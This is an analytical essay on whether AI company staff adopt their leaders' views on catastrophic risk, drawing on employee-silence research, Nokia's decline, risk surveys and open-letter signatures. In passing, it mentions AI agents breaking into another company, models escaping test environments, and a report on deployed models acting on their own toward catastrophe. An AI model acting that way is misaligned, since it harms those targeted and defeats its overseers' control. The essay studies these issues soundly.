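Detert and Burris attributed the effect of openness mainly to *psychological safety*, a person's belief that speaking up will not lead to harm. Amy Edmondson, the Harvard professor best known for studying it, told SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, that holding back is far more common than speaking freely. With Detert, Edmondson interviewed more than 230 employees of a multinational technology company. According to HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, these employees withheld both bad news and ideas for improving their work. Their silence about improvements is harder to explain by a reasonable fear of punishment, since few bosses punish people for suggesting them.

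Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, attribute such silence to unspoken rules that employees take for granted. They started from the interviews and then developed survey measures for five of these rules. The measures helped predict who stayed silent, even after allowing for other explanations. *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists the five rules: employees assume that the boss identifies with current practice and will take criticism of it personally, that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they should not go over the boss's head, that they should not embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up harms careers.

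People can follow such rules without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson write, in a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". Vendrov says he suppressed his doubts at Anthropic although no one had told him to be quiet, which sounds more like this than like fear. The rule about solid data may be especially strong at Anthropic, because Amodei has publicly criticized people who predict doom from theory. A researcher whose worry rests on a theoretical argument might wait for an experiment to confirm it, and that experiment might not be possible until the dangerous system exists.

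Encouraging employees to speak up may not stop them from withholding concerns either. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* describes voice and silence as only weakly correlated. People speak when they think it will make a difference, and hold back when they think it will hurt them. The same employee might argue with the chief executive on Slack about chip exports but never mention a doubt about the company's main strategy. A busy internal channel is therefore good evidence that employees expect the chief executive to listen, but poor evidence that they are saying everything they think.

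SIOP, citing a 2017 meta-analysis by Chamberlin, Newton and LePine, calls leadership perhaps one of the best-supported influences on whether people speak up. But MacMillan and colleagues (2020) found that employees who got on well with their leader passed on less information about threats, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps these employees didn't want to spoil the relationship, or trusted the leader to know already. Either could happen at a company whose staff admire their chief executive and assume that he has thought about the dangers more than they have.

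### How bad news stopped rising at Nokia

Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007. By 2010 its share had fallen to 34%, while Apple's had risen from 3% to 16%. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2013. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* draws on 76 interviews that Vuori and Huy (2016) conducted with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts to investigate the decline. They concluded that fear had prevented Nokia's leaders from learning how badly its software development was going.

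The leaders knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and a manager who worked closely with the chief executive recalled that he brought up touch screens at every executive meeting. Top managers, who dealt with customers, rivals and investors, feared Apple and Google, while middle managers, who spent most of their time carrying out orders, feared their superiors. Several middle managers described the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, shouting at subordinates. One remembered him warning a hall of people that 15% of them would be gone within a year if things did not improve. Managers who had never seen the chairman's outbursts had heard about them from others.

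Because top managers feared Apple, they demanded new phones faster. One software manager who would not promise the impossible lost responsibilities, while executives trusted others who would. Most managers learned to accept deadlines they did not believe in. When work fell behind, one unit kept quiet, hoping another would have to admit a delay first. One manager recalled moving the points on a chart, as a supervisor had instructed, to give executives a better impression.

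Executives who knew software well could have noticed the problem by trying the unfinished phones, but Nokia's top managers admitted that they did not. In their meetings, the next smartphone was always expected within a month or two, even when it arrived a year or more late, so they saw no point in starting improvements that would take six months. Nokia kept patching its old operating system to get the next phone out, and quality declined. The executives still thought their demands were realistic and kept pressing for speed.

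The leaders' public statements probably made this worse. One top manager told Vuori and Huy that his hair had stood on end when he learned which operating system the iPhone would use. But in public, executives played down the danger to protect sales and morale, and one pointed out that the iPhone lacked 3G, a faster mobile connection. Several middle managers said they had thought the iPhone was a bad phone, and one cited its lack of 3G. They may have formed this opinion on their own, since Nokia was proud of its radio technology. But if they got it from their leaders, the leaders had persuaded their staff of something they did not believe themselves, and lost the help of people who might otherwise have been just as worried.

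It's easy to explain a failure after everyone knows about it, and middle managers have a reason to blame frightening bosses. As a precaution, Vuori and Huy asked people at several levels about the same events, and found a book written in 2008 that already described an atmosphere of fear at Nokia. They also showed their explanation to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 agreed with it. They sent a summary to another group of 331 former managers. Only 37 replied, but 34 of them confirmed the main findings.

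A study of a single company still can't show that fear caused the failure. Vuori and Huy mention that Steve Jobs frightened people at Apple, which did very well. They suggest that he understood the products too thoroughly for anyone to mislead him. They may be right, which would be somewhat reassuring about Amodei and Hassabis, who have both done AI research. But with only two companies to compare, many other differences between them could explain the result equally well.

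### Whether AI companies are different

Nokia's managers had unusually good reasons to keep their jobs, because Finland had few other technology companies of similar standing. Leading AI researchers are scarce, many are rich, and they can often move to a competitor within weeks, so they should find it easier to speak up. At Nokia, the few managers with money and achievements of their own were less afraid of their superiors. But Vuori and Huy report that one of them, a software leader who had earned millions of euros and contradicted top managers directly, ended up "completely sidelined".

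In a survey of 439 full-time employees, described in *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, Detert, Burris and David Harrison found that people held back about as much whatever their income or education. This suggests that a high salary on its own won't make someone outspoken. The survey is weak evidence about people who never need to work again, because few of those surveyed can have been as rich as the average Anthropic employee.

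Dissatisfied employees who can leave easily may also speak up less, because they can resign instead of arguing. The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice between exit and voice in 1970. *Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) applies his idea to employees who have psychologically detached from their employer, which can happen well before they resign. If AI researchers who disagree with their leader tend to move to a rival, each company will sound more united than the profession as a whole, even if nobody is afraid to speak up.

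Owning company shares discourages employees from dissenting, even when they could easily find another job. If a public warning lowers the share price, the employee who gave it and all their colleagues may lose money, so that employee may worry more about annoying friends at work than about annoying the chief executive. Contracts can add to this pressure.

The effect of belief in the mission is harder to assess. Someone who joined to prevent a catastrophe has a strong reason to report a danger, and may be ashamed to keep quiet about it. But the same person may think that criticism will help a less careful competitor. The restaurant study found that inspiration alone did not reliably lead people to speak, so we can't assume that committed employees will be candid.

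Secrecy probably encourages silence more clearly. At Nokia, only a small group understood how good the competing phones had become, and other employees saw no reason for alarm. AI companies restrict some information to prevent leaks, so an employee may know of a worrying result but not whether anyone has explained it. Secrecy also makes it harder to get the solid data that the employee may feel they need before speaking. Nokia's customers could eventually see that its phones were bad, but an AI company might be wrong about a rare catastrophic risk for years before any event revealed the mistake.

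What employees hold back should also depend on what their leader wants to hear. Nokia's executives wanted good news about software, so the news they got was too optimistic. Employees might be more reluctant to say that the danger is exaggerated if their chief executive often warns of catastrophe, but might hide their alarm if their leader dislikes such warnings. Silence can therefore make staff seem more or less worried than they are, and it could do both at the same company. For example, an Anthropic employee might hesitate to call the risk of extinction negligible, and also hesitate to say that it is high enough to justify stopping.

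Nobody can yet repeat the donation study's best test at the leading AI companies, because none of the three main companies has changed its leader since Anthropic's founding in 2021, apart from a few days in 2023 when OpenAI's board removed Altman. However, many researchers have moved between these companies, and some will have made donations large enough to appear in the public records. If their donations shifted towards the new chief executive's candidates only after the move, that would suggest that the chief executive influenced them. A shift before the move would suggest that they had moved to a company they already agreed with.

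## Do employees' risk estimates follow the leader's?

Few employees of AI companies have publicly given a numerical estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The best-known estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his posts responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation, in which he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

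Hubinger may be considerably more pessimistic than Amodei, his chief executive, although their estimates look similar. Hubinger puts the chance that every human dies within ten years above 10%. In 2023 Amodei gave a range of 10% to 25% for a civilization-scale catastrophe with no deadline, and Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代最新访谈* (2026) attributes the same range to him in its summary of a June 2026 interview. Hubinger's estimate for Amodei's event would have to be at least as high as his estimate for extinction, and probably a good deal higher, because civilization could collapse without everyone dying. "Above 10%" is also only a lower bound, so his estimate for extinction could be 11% or 80%.

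He can sound much calmer about today's AI, so an employee's risk estimate is hard to interpret without knowing which systems it covers. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" but worried about models that might soon improve themselves. He was also an internal reviewer of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), which found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe.

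### Numbers from other employees

Other estimates are harder to date or define. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the sabotage report and is married to Daniela Amodei, at 50%. It gives no date for his estimate, so he may have made it before he joined Anthropic. OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024) reports that current and former OpenAI staff put the chance of catastrophic or extinction-level harm at up to 70%. That is only the highest estimate, and the others could have been far lower.

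Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board in September 2026, is on the same list as Karnofsky, at 46%. In *My views on “doom”* (Christiano, 2023), that was his probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave 22% for an AI takeover in the same post. Compared with a chief executive, Christiano could look alarmed or moderate depending on which number is used.

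| Who | Company | Date | Estimate | Event and deadline | Chief executive's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Amodei: 10–25% for a civilization-scale catastrophe |
| Karnofsky | Anthropic | Unknown, in print by 2025 | 50% | "Doom", undefined | As above |
| Some current and former staff | OpenAI | June 2024 | Up to 70% | Catastrophic or extinction-level harm, no deadline | Altman: none |
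| Christiano | OpenAI (former) | April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | Altman: none |
| Christiano | OpenAI (former) | April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | Altman: none |
| LeCun | Meta | In print by February 2025 | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe, no deadline | Zuckerberg: none |

The last row, from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), fits the idea that Meta's staff share Zuckerberg's low opinion of doomsday talk. But LeCun was a famous scientist with firm views and could as easily have influenced Zuckerberg.

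If Amodei's estimate strongly influenced his staff's, theirs should cluster near it, but Karnofsky's is twice the top of the range. The two men also had plenty of time to influence each other, since they shared a house in 2016, according to the interviewer in Huxiu. But an estimate far from the leader's doesn't rule out a weaker influence. Suppose everyone at a company moves their estimate a fifth of the way toward a leader's 25%. Someone who would have said 1% now says 5.8%, and someone who would have said 70% says 61%. Their estimates are still so far apart that they seem to have been reached independently. To detect the leader's influence, one would need to know what each person would have said without it.

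Estimates can also cluster without a leader's influence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gives 10% or more, though Hassabis has never been more specific than "non-zero". Ten is a convenient round number, and Axios suggests that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Two people who both say 10% may agree only that the risk is serious and that they can't calculate it.

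Employees' public risk estimates are probably higher than those of the staff as a whole. An engineer who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to post about it, and reporters have little reason to quote the post. Calmer employees do appear in anonymous interviews. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that people had an "all or nothing view" of self-improving AI, and that the change seemed much more gradual. The same researcher praised the company's leaders for raising such worries, so in this case the leaders' encouragement had not led the researcher to adopt the most dramatic view.

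### Why senior staff might be more worried

Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, also responded to Coxon. He gave no probability but wrote that at AI developers, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said he was posting in a personal capacity. If he is right, the pattern still doesn't prove that concern spreads from the top, because it could have other causes.

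Leaders may influence their employees' risk estimates. Senior employees spend more time with executives, so they would absorb more of an executive's alarm. If so, the pattern should reverse at a company whose leader dismisses the danger, with senior staff less worried than junior staff.

Alternatively, the most worried people may have joined first. Many of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and have had years to rise through the company. If so, concern should depend on when people joined, not on their rank. A manager hired from outside in 2026 would be no more worried than a junior engineer who started the same week. A company could also create the pattern by promoting people who already share its leaders' concern.

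Another possible explanation is that senior staff have more information. They see unreleased models and safety test results, and they have watched more generations of models improve. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, described recruits who arrived skeptical of long-term dangers, found the systems much more capable than they had expected, and became concerned (see *Notable quotes*). A participant in Field and colleagues' interviews likewise credited "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". If information is the cause, a junior employee with access to the newest model should be more worried than a senior one without it.

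Kaplan's account is plausible, but it comes from one of the leaders whose influence is in question. His recruits also looked at the models alongside colleagues who could tell them what a steep rise in capability meant. A skeptic at a company that saw the rise as good news might have drawn a more optimistic conclusion from the same data.

Marks's observation also seems to conflict with what Mills heard from employees at several companies, who thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Perhaps concern rises with seniority among researchers but not among executives. Coxon offered another explanation in the post that Axios quotes, saying that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. Junior employees who mostly know the public version could then wrongly think their bosses are complacent.

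Both Hubinger's "we" and Marks's "AI developers believe" are claims about what colleagues think, and people close to a field can misjudge it. In 2017, the researcher who later ran the survey described in *Existential risk from AI survey results* predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five organizations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would put the chance of a certain kind of AI catastrophe above 10%. When he ran the survey in 2021, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of these organizations (58%) gave an answer above 10% to a similar question, though he thought the field had partly changed since his prediction. Marks knows his colleagues better than an outsider does, but he probably talks about extinction most with those who want to talk about it.

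### Surveys of researchers

That survey is the closest thing to an early record of opinion among lab staff. In May 2021, it went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 (38%) replied. They estimated how likely each of two problems was to make the future drastically worse than it could have been. The median was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The quoted answers range from about 2% to 98%. One OpenAI safety researcher gave 25% and 30%.

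Only 27 people named an employer, and none of them named DeepMind, so the sample can't show whether staff agreed with their own leaders. But the survey came a year before Amodei's memo to staff, which gave a figure of 20% to 30%. His figure refers to a different event, but its match with the survey results suggests that it was ordinary among people who worked on AI risk. Someone who came to Anthropic from that community and said 25% might never have heard Amodei's figure, since both of them could have learned to think about the question there.

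Estimates in the wider field are lower. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, 1,321 people answered a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and Kestin and Soares give the median as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. A mean three times the median implies that a minority gave very high numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. Estimates of at least 10% are therefore common even among researchers who don't work for Amodei, though Hubinger's differs from theirs in having a ten-year deadline.

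The median answer in 2022 had also been 5%. Between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Altman spoke of "lights out for all of us", yet the median didn't move. This is weak evidence against the idea that famous executives can easily change researchers' estimates, because most of those surveyed don't work for Altman and because people like round numbers. Many could also have moved from 2% to 4% without changing the median.

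None of these figures separates AI company staff from other respondents. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) does, and compares their forecasts with those of economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The forecasts are about the American economy, not extinction. The median AI company employee expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year and a small decline in labor force participation, in line with demographic trends. The medians of the other four groups were the same.

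The median forecast is some of the best evidence that employees don't simply adopt the most striking predictions in their industry. Employees who had absorbed Amodei's warning about entry-level white-collar jobs might be expected to predict something more dramatic than economists do. But the warning and the forecast could both be true, since people who lose a job usually look for another and so stay in the labor force, and not every AI company has a leader who talks like Amodei.

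The Forecasting Research Institute's repeated surveys of a panel of experts suggest the same thing. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the median expert expected significantly less AI progress than the leaders of the top companies did. It found no systematic difference between people in industry and computer scientists, economists or policy specialists. But "industry" covers far more than three companies, so a strong effect within Anthropic could be lost in the average.

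Expectations about progress also affect estimates of risk. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that forecasters thought a global AI catastrophe was about five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. A leader could therefore raise employees' p(doom) without mentioning risk, by convincing them that AI will amount to a country of geniuses in two years. Anyone who checked only whether employees' estimates moved toward the leader's stated p(doom) would miss this effect.

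### Which risks come to mind

Employees may agree with their leader on a probability but worry about something else. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe the University College London survey that asked researchers for their single biggest worry. They invited 99,516 people in mid-2024, had a response rate of 7.6%, and analyzed 4,260 replies. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6% of answers to this question, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk made up 3.4%, and alignment and control another 4%.

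These results don't contradict those of AI Impacts, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news. But the gap between the two surveys shows how much a leader can influence what employees discuss. If many people privately consider extinction possible but seldom think about it, a chief executive who brings it up every two weeks could make it a normal topic without changing anyone's estimate.

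About three-quarters of the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked in universities or research organizations. Researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, and to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. The paper reports no such difference for existential risk. People who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment more often than those who didn't (5% against 1%). Believing that AGI is inevitable may therefore matter more than working for a company, though leading AI companies probably attract people with that belief and reinforce it.

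There is less evidence about emphasis inside particular companies. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that year that its safety work focused more on practical harms than on theoretical ones such as an intelligence explosion, the runaway growth that might follow if AI systems improved themselves. This fits Altman's framing in "The Gentle Singularity", published that June. It also fits OpenAI's business, since a company with hundreds of millions of users has to deal with abuse and self-harm every day, regardless of how its chief executive frames risk.

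The emphasis was different a few months later in interviews by Field and colleagues, where 20 of 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The difference is partly due to method, because Field and colleagues recruited many participants for their interest in the subject and asked them about it for up to an hour, while French-Owen described what he had noticed at work. Participants also tended to report that colleagues at their own organization thought as they did. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. These patterns are consistent with a leader's influence, but equally with the influence of colleagues, selection, and the experience of watching models improve.

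OpenAI's leaders had changed their emphasis by September 2026. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing toward self-improving models risky and favored slowing down, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). If another engineer now described OpenAI's safety work as French-Owen did, that would suggest its staff's priorities depend more on their daily tasks than on what leaders say. A different description would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company in the meantime, which could also have changed employees' views.

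### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to ask the same employees the same question for several years. A company could ask each recruit for an anonymous risk estimate before their first all-hands meeting, ask again every year, and add rounds just before and after the chief executive publishes an essay on risk. Each round should begin with an open question like O'Donovan's, so that employees answer it before a question about extinction can influence them. The question about probability should then name one event and one deadline. Recording each person's rank, joining date and access to unreleased models would also help researchers distinguish between the explanations of Marks's remark.

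Following the same employees over time matters because departures can shift the average estimate even if nobody changes their mind, which could be mistaken for persuasion. Suppose ten employees say 5% and ten say 25%, for an average of 15%. If half of the first group resigns, the average rises to just over 18%. Following individuals also makes small effects easier to detect. With separate samples, an experimenter would need about 340 people in each group to detect the modest anchoring effect calculated earlier. If people's answers in two rounds had a correlation of 0.8, comparing how much each person's answer changed would reduce that to about 135.

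Comparing employees at two companies would help separate the effect of a leader's essay from the effect of other news. Suppose the average risk estimate among Anthropic employees rises from 14% to 20% in the month Amodei publishes an essay, while the average at Google DeepMind rises from 12% to 16%. Events that affected both companies equally would explain four points of Anthropic's increase, leaving two for the essay. This would probably underestimate the essay's effect, because people at Google DeepMind also read Amodei, and the essay could have raised their estimates too.

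No leading company appears to have published its employees' risk estimates. The practical difficulties of collecting them are modest, since Anthropic already surveys its staff about their concerns. The legal difficulties may be larger, and company lawyers might prefer that nobody collect the estimates. A spreadsheet showing that the average employee expects a one-in-six chance of catastrophe could end up in court records, as Amodei's 2022 memo did.

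## Open letters: what staff signed and who moved first

Few employees of AI companies have published a risk estimate, but well over a thousand have signed open letters. Their signatures are good evidence of the range of views employees voice, because they are public and roughly dated, and because leaders sometimes sign the same text. They are much cruder evidence of what employees believe, because a signatory can only accept or reject wording that someone else chose. A missing name could mean disagreement, fear, indifference or that the person never received the letter.

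### Three earlier letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, and so did many of their employees. The *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the organizers hoped to create *common knowledge* of how many experts shared those concerns. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. An engineer who had privately feared extinction could now see that the boss took the risk seriously.

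The statement can't show who persuaded whom, since leaders and staff appeared on the same list. It also proposed no remedy, so Altman, who favored releasing stronger models gradually, could sign it alongside someone who wanted those models banned.

The next letter came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, signed even though he had voted as a board member to remove Altman days earlier. Some employees reportedly felt pressure from colleagues to sign, and a planned sale of staff shares seemed to depend on Altman's return. Anyone who agreed with the board and refused to sign would have been one of a few dozen holdouts among people who feared for their jobs and their money. Nearly everyone was willing to sign, but that doesn't show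 what they thought of Altman's judgment about risk.

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Google and OpenAI were said to be negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signatories accused the government of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". When the letter had about 450 signatures, about half were anonymous.

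These employees sided with a rival's chief executive on a deal that their own leaders might have been about to make. That is hard to explain if staff only repeat what their own leader has already said. But many signed anonymously, which suggests they felt that taking this position was risky, whether because of their employers, the government or hostile strangers online.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

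Employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026, with 1,134 signatures. Bloomberg had already reported that the letter was circulating, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The full text is on the letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that AI might create a dramatically better future, but might also start to improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that society might then need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

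The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories and said that "they don't want a pause". Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised the wording because people could sign without thinking that the time to slow down had come or accepting any particular view of how bad things could get.

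This made the letter a success but makes the signatures harder to interpret. An engineer with a p(doom) of 1% and one with a p(doom) of 60% could both sign it sincerely. Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, complained that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes break out of a test environment, while signatories could mean machines that replace humanity. He also objected that "To realize AI's potential" presents AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. Mowshowitz thought that too harsh, though he too would have preferred a stronger text.

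The letter has all the parts of a frame as Entman defines it. The problem is runaway automated research, the cause is competition, and the remedy is a set of tools that governments help to build. It assigns no responsibility to the signatories' employers, so employees could sign it without contradicting their company's leaders.

The letter's main factual premise also comes from those employers. The signatories wrote that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Many of them do this research and could have described what they had seen themselves. Perhaps confidentiality made that difficult, or they thought the companies' opinion would carry more weight in Washington. But outsiders who want independent testimony from employees get a report of what the companies think.

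The day after the letter appeared, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He could have meant anything from minor edits to the central request. Either way, the agreement between OpenAI's position and the letter its employees signed is partly a result of the company's involvement, so the two can't count as separate opinions.

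### Who signed

Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Google DeepMind's strategy chief and its head of AI safety also signed, along with Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also names Sutskever, who had since left OpenAI, as a signatory.

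Altman and Hassabis were not on the first day's list, but they did not necessarily oppose the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it by the next day, Mowshowitz reports, and Hassabis had said in January that he would favor a slower pace. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could therefore sign without seeming disloyal.

Mowshowitz found only one company conspicuously missing, Musk's xAI. Musk's estimate of the risk is close to Amodei's. If a leader's estimate were enough to get employees talking about risk, xAI should have been well represented. Its absence suggests that the estimate matters less than whether a company treats risk as part of its work, but it could also mean the organizers had few contacts there.

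The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day. The signature, anonymity and comment figures below are counts from that copy. The staff numbers are LinkedIn figures that Andrew Trask collected the same day and Mowshowitz reprinted.

| Company | Signatures | Anonymous | Share anonymous | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff who signed | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 5,567 | 9.6% | 22 |
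| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 10,473 | 3.2% | 15 |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% | 16 |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | Not collected | Unknown | 14 |

The remaining 18 signatories worked for smaller AI companies or for firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. Three of them were anonymous, which brings the total to 267.

Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's and about five times as likely as Google DeepMind's. This is consistent with employees following their leader, since Amodei was the only one of the three chief executives to sign. But Anthropic's way of hiring would produce the same pattern by selecting people already inclined to sign. News of the letter may also have spread faster there.

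The percentages are approximate. LinkedIn probably overstates Anthropic's size, since the company reported 5,300 employees in November, after months of hiring. The Google signatories include people outside DeepMind, such as a security executive at Google Cloud, so DeepMind's share is below 1.9%. Neither error is large enough to change the order of the companies. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees did not sign on the first day, although their chief executive had. Whatever influence Amodei has, it did not unite his employees the way loyalty to Altman united OpenAI's in 2023.

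The share of anonymous signatures fits less well with the idea that employees follow their leader. If a chief executive's signature makes it safe to sign openly, Anthropic should have the lowest share of anonymous names. But its share is higher than that of OpenAI, whose chief executive didn't sign, and that of Meta, whose chief executive has long disliked doomsday talk. Few Meta employees signed, though, and four more anonymous signatures would have raised its share to Anthropic's. One possible reason is that reluctant people sign a letter only when many colleagues do, so a company with more signatures also has more people who want to hide their names.

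Google's much higher share of anonymous signers is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz mentions endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic but none from Google, and Google employees have other executives to worry about besides Hassabis. But people also withhold their names for reasons unrelated to management, such as a visa application or a wish to avoid online abuse.

Across three letters, a larger share of signatures were anonymous when the letter concerned things the signatories' own companies were doing or might do. About half the signatures on "We Will Not Be Divided" were anonymous, as were six of 13 on a 2024 letter that asked AI companies to let employees warn the public, according to The Hill. The share was about a quarter on "Pacing the Frontier," which addressed Washington and which several of the companies' leaders had signed.

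### What signatories added in their own words

Seventy people added a comment on the first day. The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier*, labels all comments as the employees' own views, not their companies'. Comments are better evidence than signatures because the employees chose the words. But only 6% of signatories left one, and they may have been the letter's strongest supporters.

Meta's signatories were the most likely to comment. Nearly a quarter did, compared with about 4% at Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who signs a letter about AI risk may feel more need to explain why at a company where few others sign, while a signature at Anthropic probably needs no explanation.

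Only three of the 70 comments in akrolsmir's copy appeal to the position of a particular leader or company. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI strongly agrees with the company's view that decisions about the pace of progress should be democratic. Stephanie Chan of Google names Hassabis as a prominent supporter of the ability to slow down. Walker Smith, who works for Meta, opens with "Hassabis was right". Jon Wolverton of Google could count as a fourth, for writing that most industry leaders put "an uncomfortably high probability" on things going terribly wrong. No other commenter comes closer to citing a leader's p(doom), and none of the 70 gives a probability of their own.

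More commenters describe what they have seen. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, calls the recent pace a shock. Alex Cloud of Anthropic used to write code and ask Claude for suggestions, but now writes no code and gives Claude instructions instead. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude, writes that the models do more of the work every month. Anthropic had used the same kind of evidence in June, so Cloud and Joseph could have picked up the argument from the company, but they are very unlikely to be wrong about whether they still write code.

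The comments also show little sign of staff repeating their leader's favorite themes. Amodei often warns about China, but none of the 22 comments from Anthropic mentions it, while one from OpenAI and two from Google do. One of the Google comments, by Michael Thiessen, suggests working with China on safety. Amodei used to give new employees a history of the atomic bomb, but two of the three comments that compare AI to nuclear technology come from OpenAI. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI shares Altman's concern that restricting AI could concentrate power, but so does Luke Drago of Thinking Machines. Many of the comments are only a sentence long, so a missing theme is weak evidence.

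### How far they were willing to go

Most commenters, like the letter, ask for the option of slowing down. About eight seem to favor actually slowing down, though some comments are too brief to classify with confidence. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". David Clyde, also of OpenAI, is afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett of Anthropic sees "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".

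Three others go beyond the letter. Micah Carroll of OpenAI writes that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". In 2023 Altman had dismissed stopping forever as neither possible nor desirable, so Carroll was publicly keeping open an option that his chief executive had rejected. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, calls building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Amodei had asked people in his January essay to avoid language of that sort. Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, demands binding regulation now, which goes further than the letter but not further than Amodei, who had by then asked for a federal agency with the power to block dangerous models.

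Whether an employee gives stronger warnings about AI than the leader therefore depends on the company. At Meta, even a mild warning goes further than Zuckerberg, who is dismissive of the risk. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety tests there, compares trying to control a superintelligence to playing chess against one: "You will just lose." At least three other Meta commenters mention catastrophe or loss of control. Zuckerberg's attitude did not stop them, but 62 people are a tiny fraction of Meta's staff, and they were presumably those least deterred by it.

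About ten commenters are more cautious than the letter. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warns that a badly planned attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its edge. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, signed despite being wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. Commenters range from people who doubt that a slowdown will ever be needed to people who could imagine a permanent ban.

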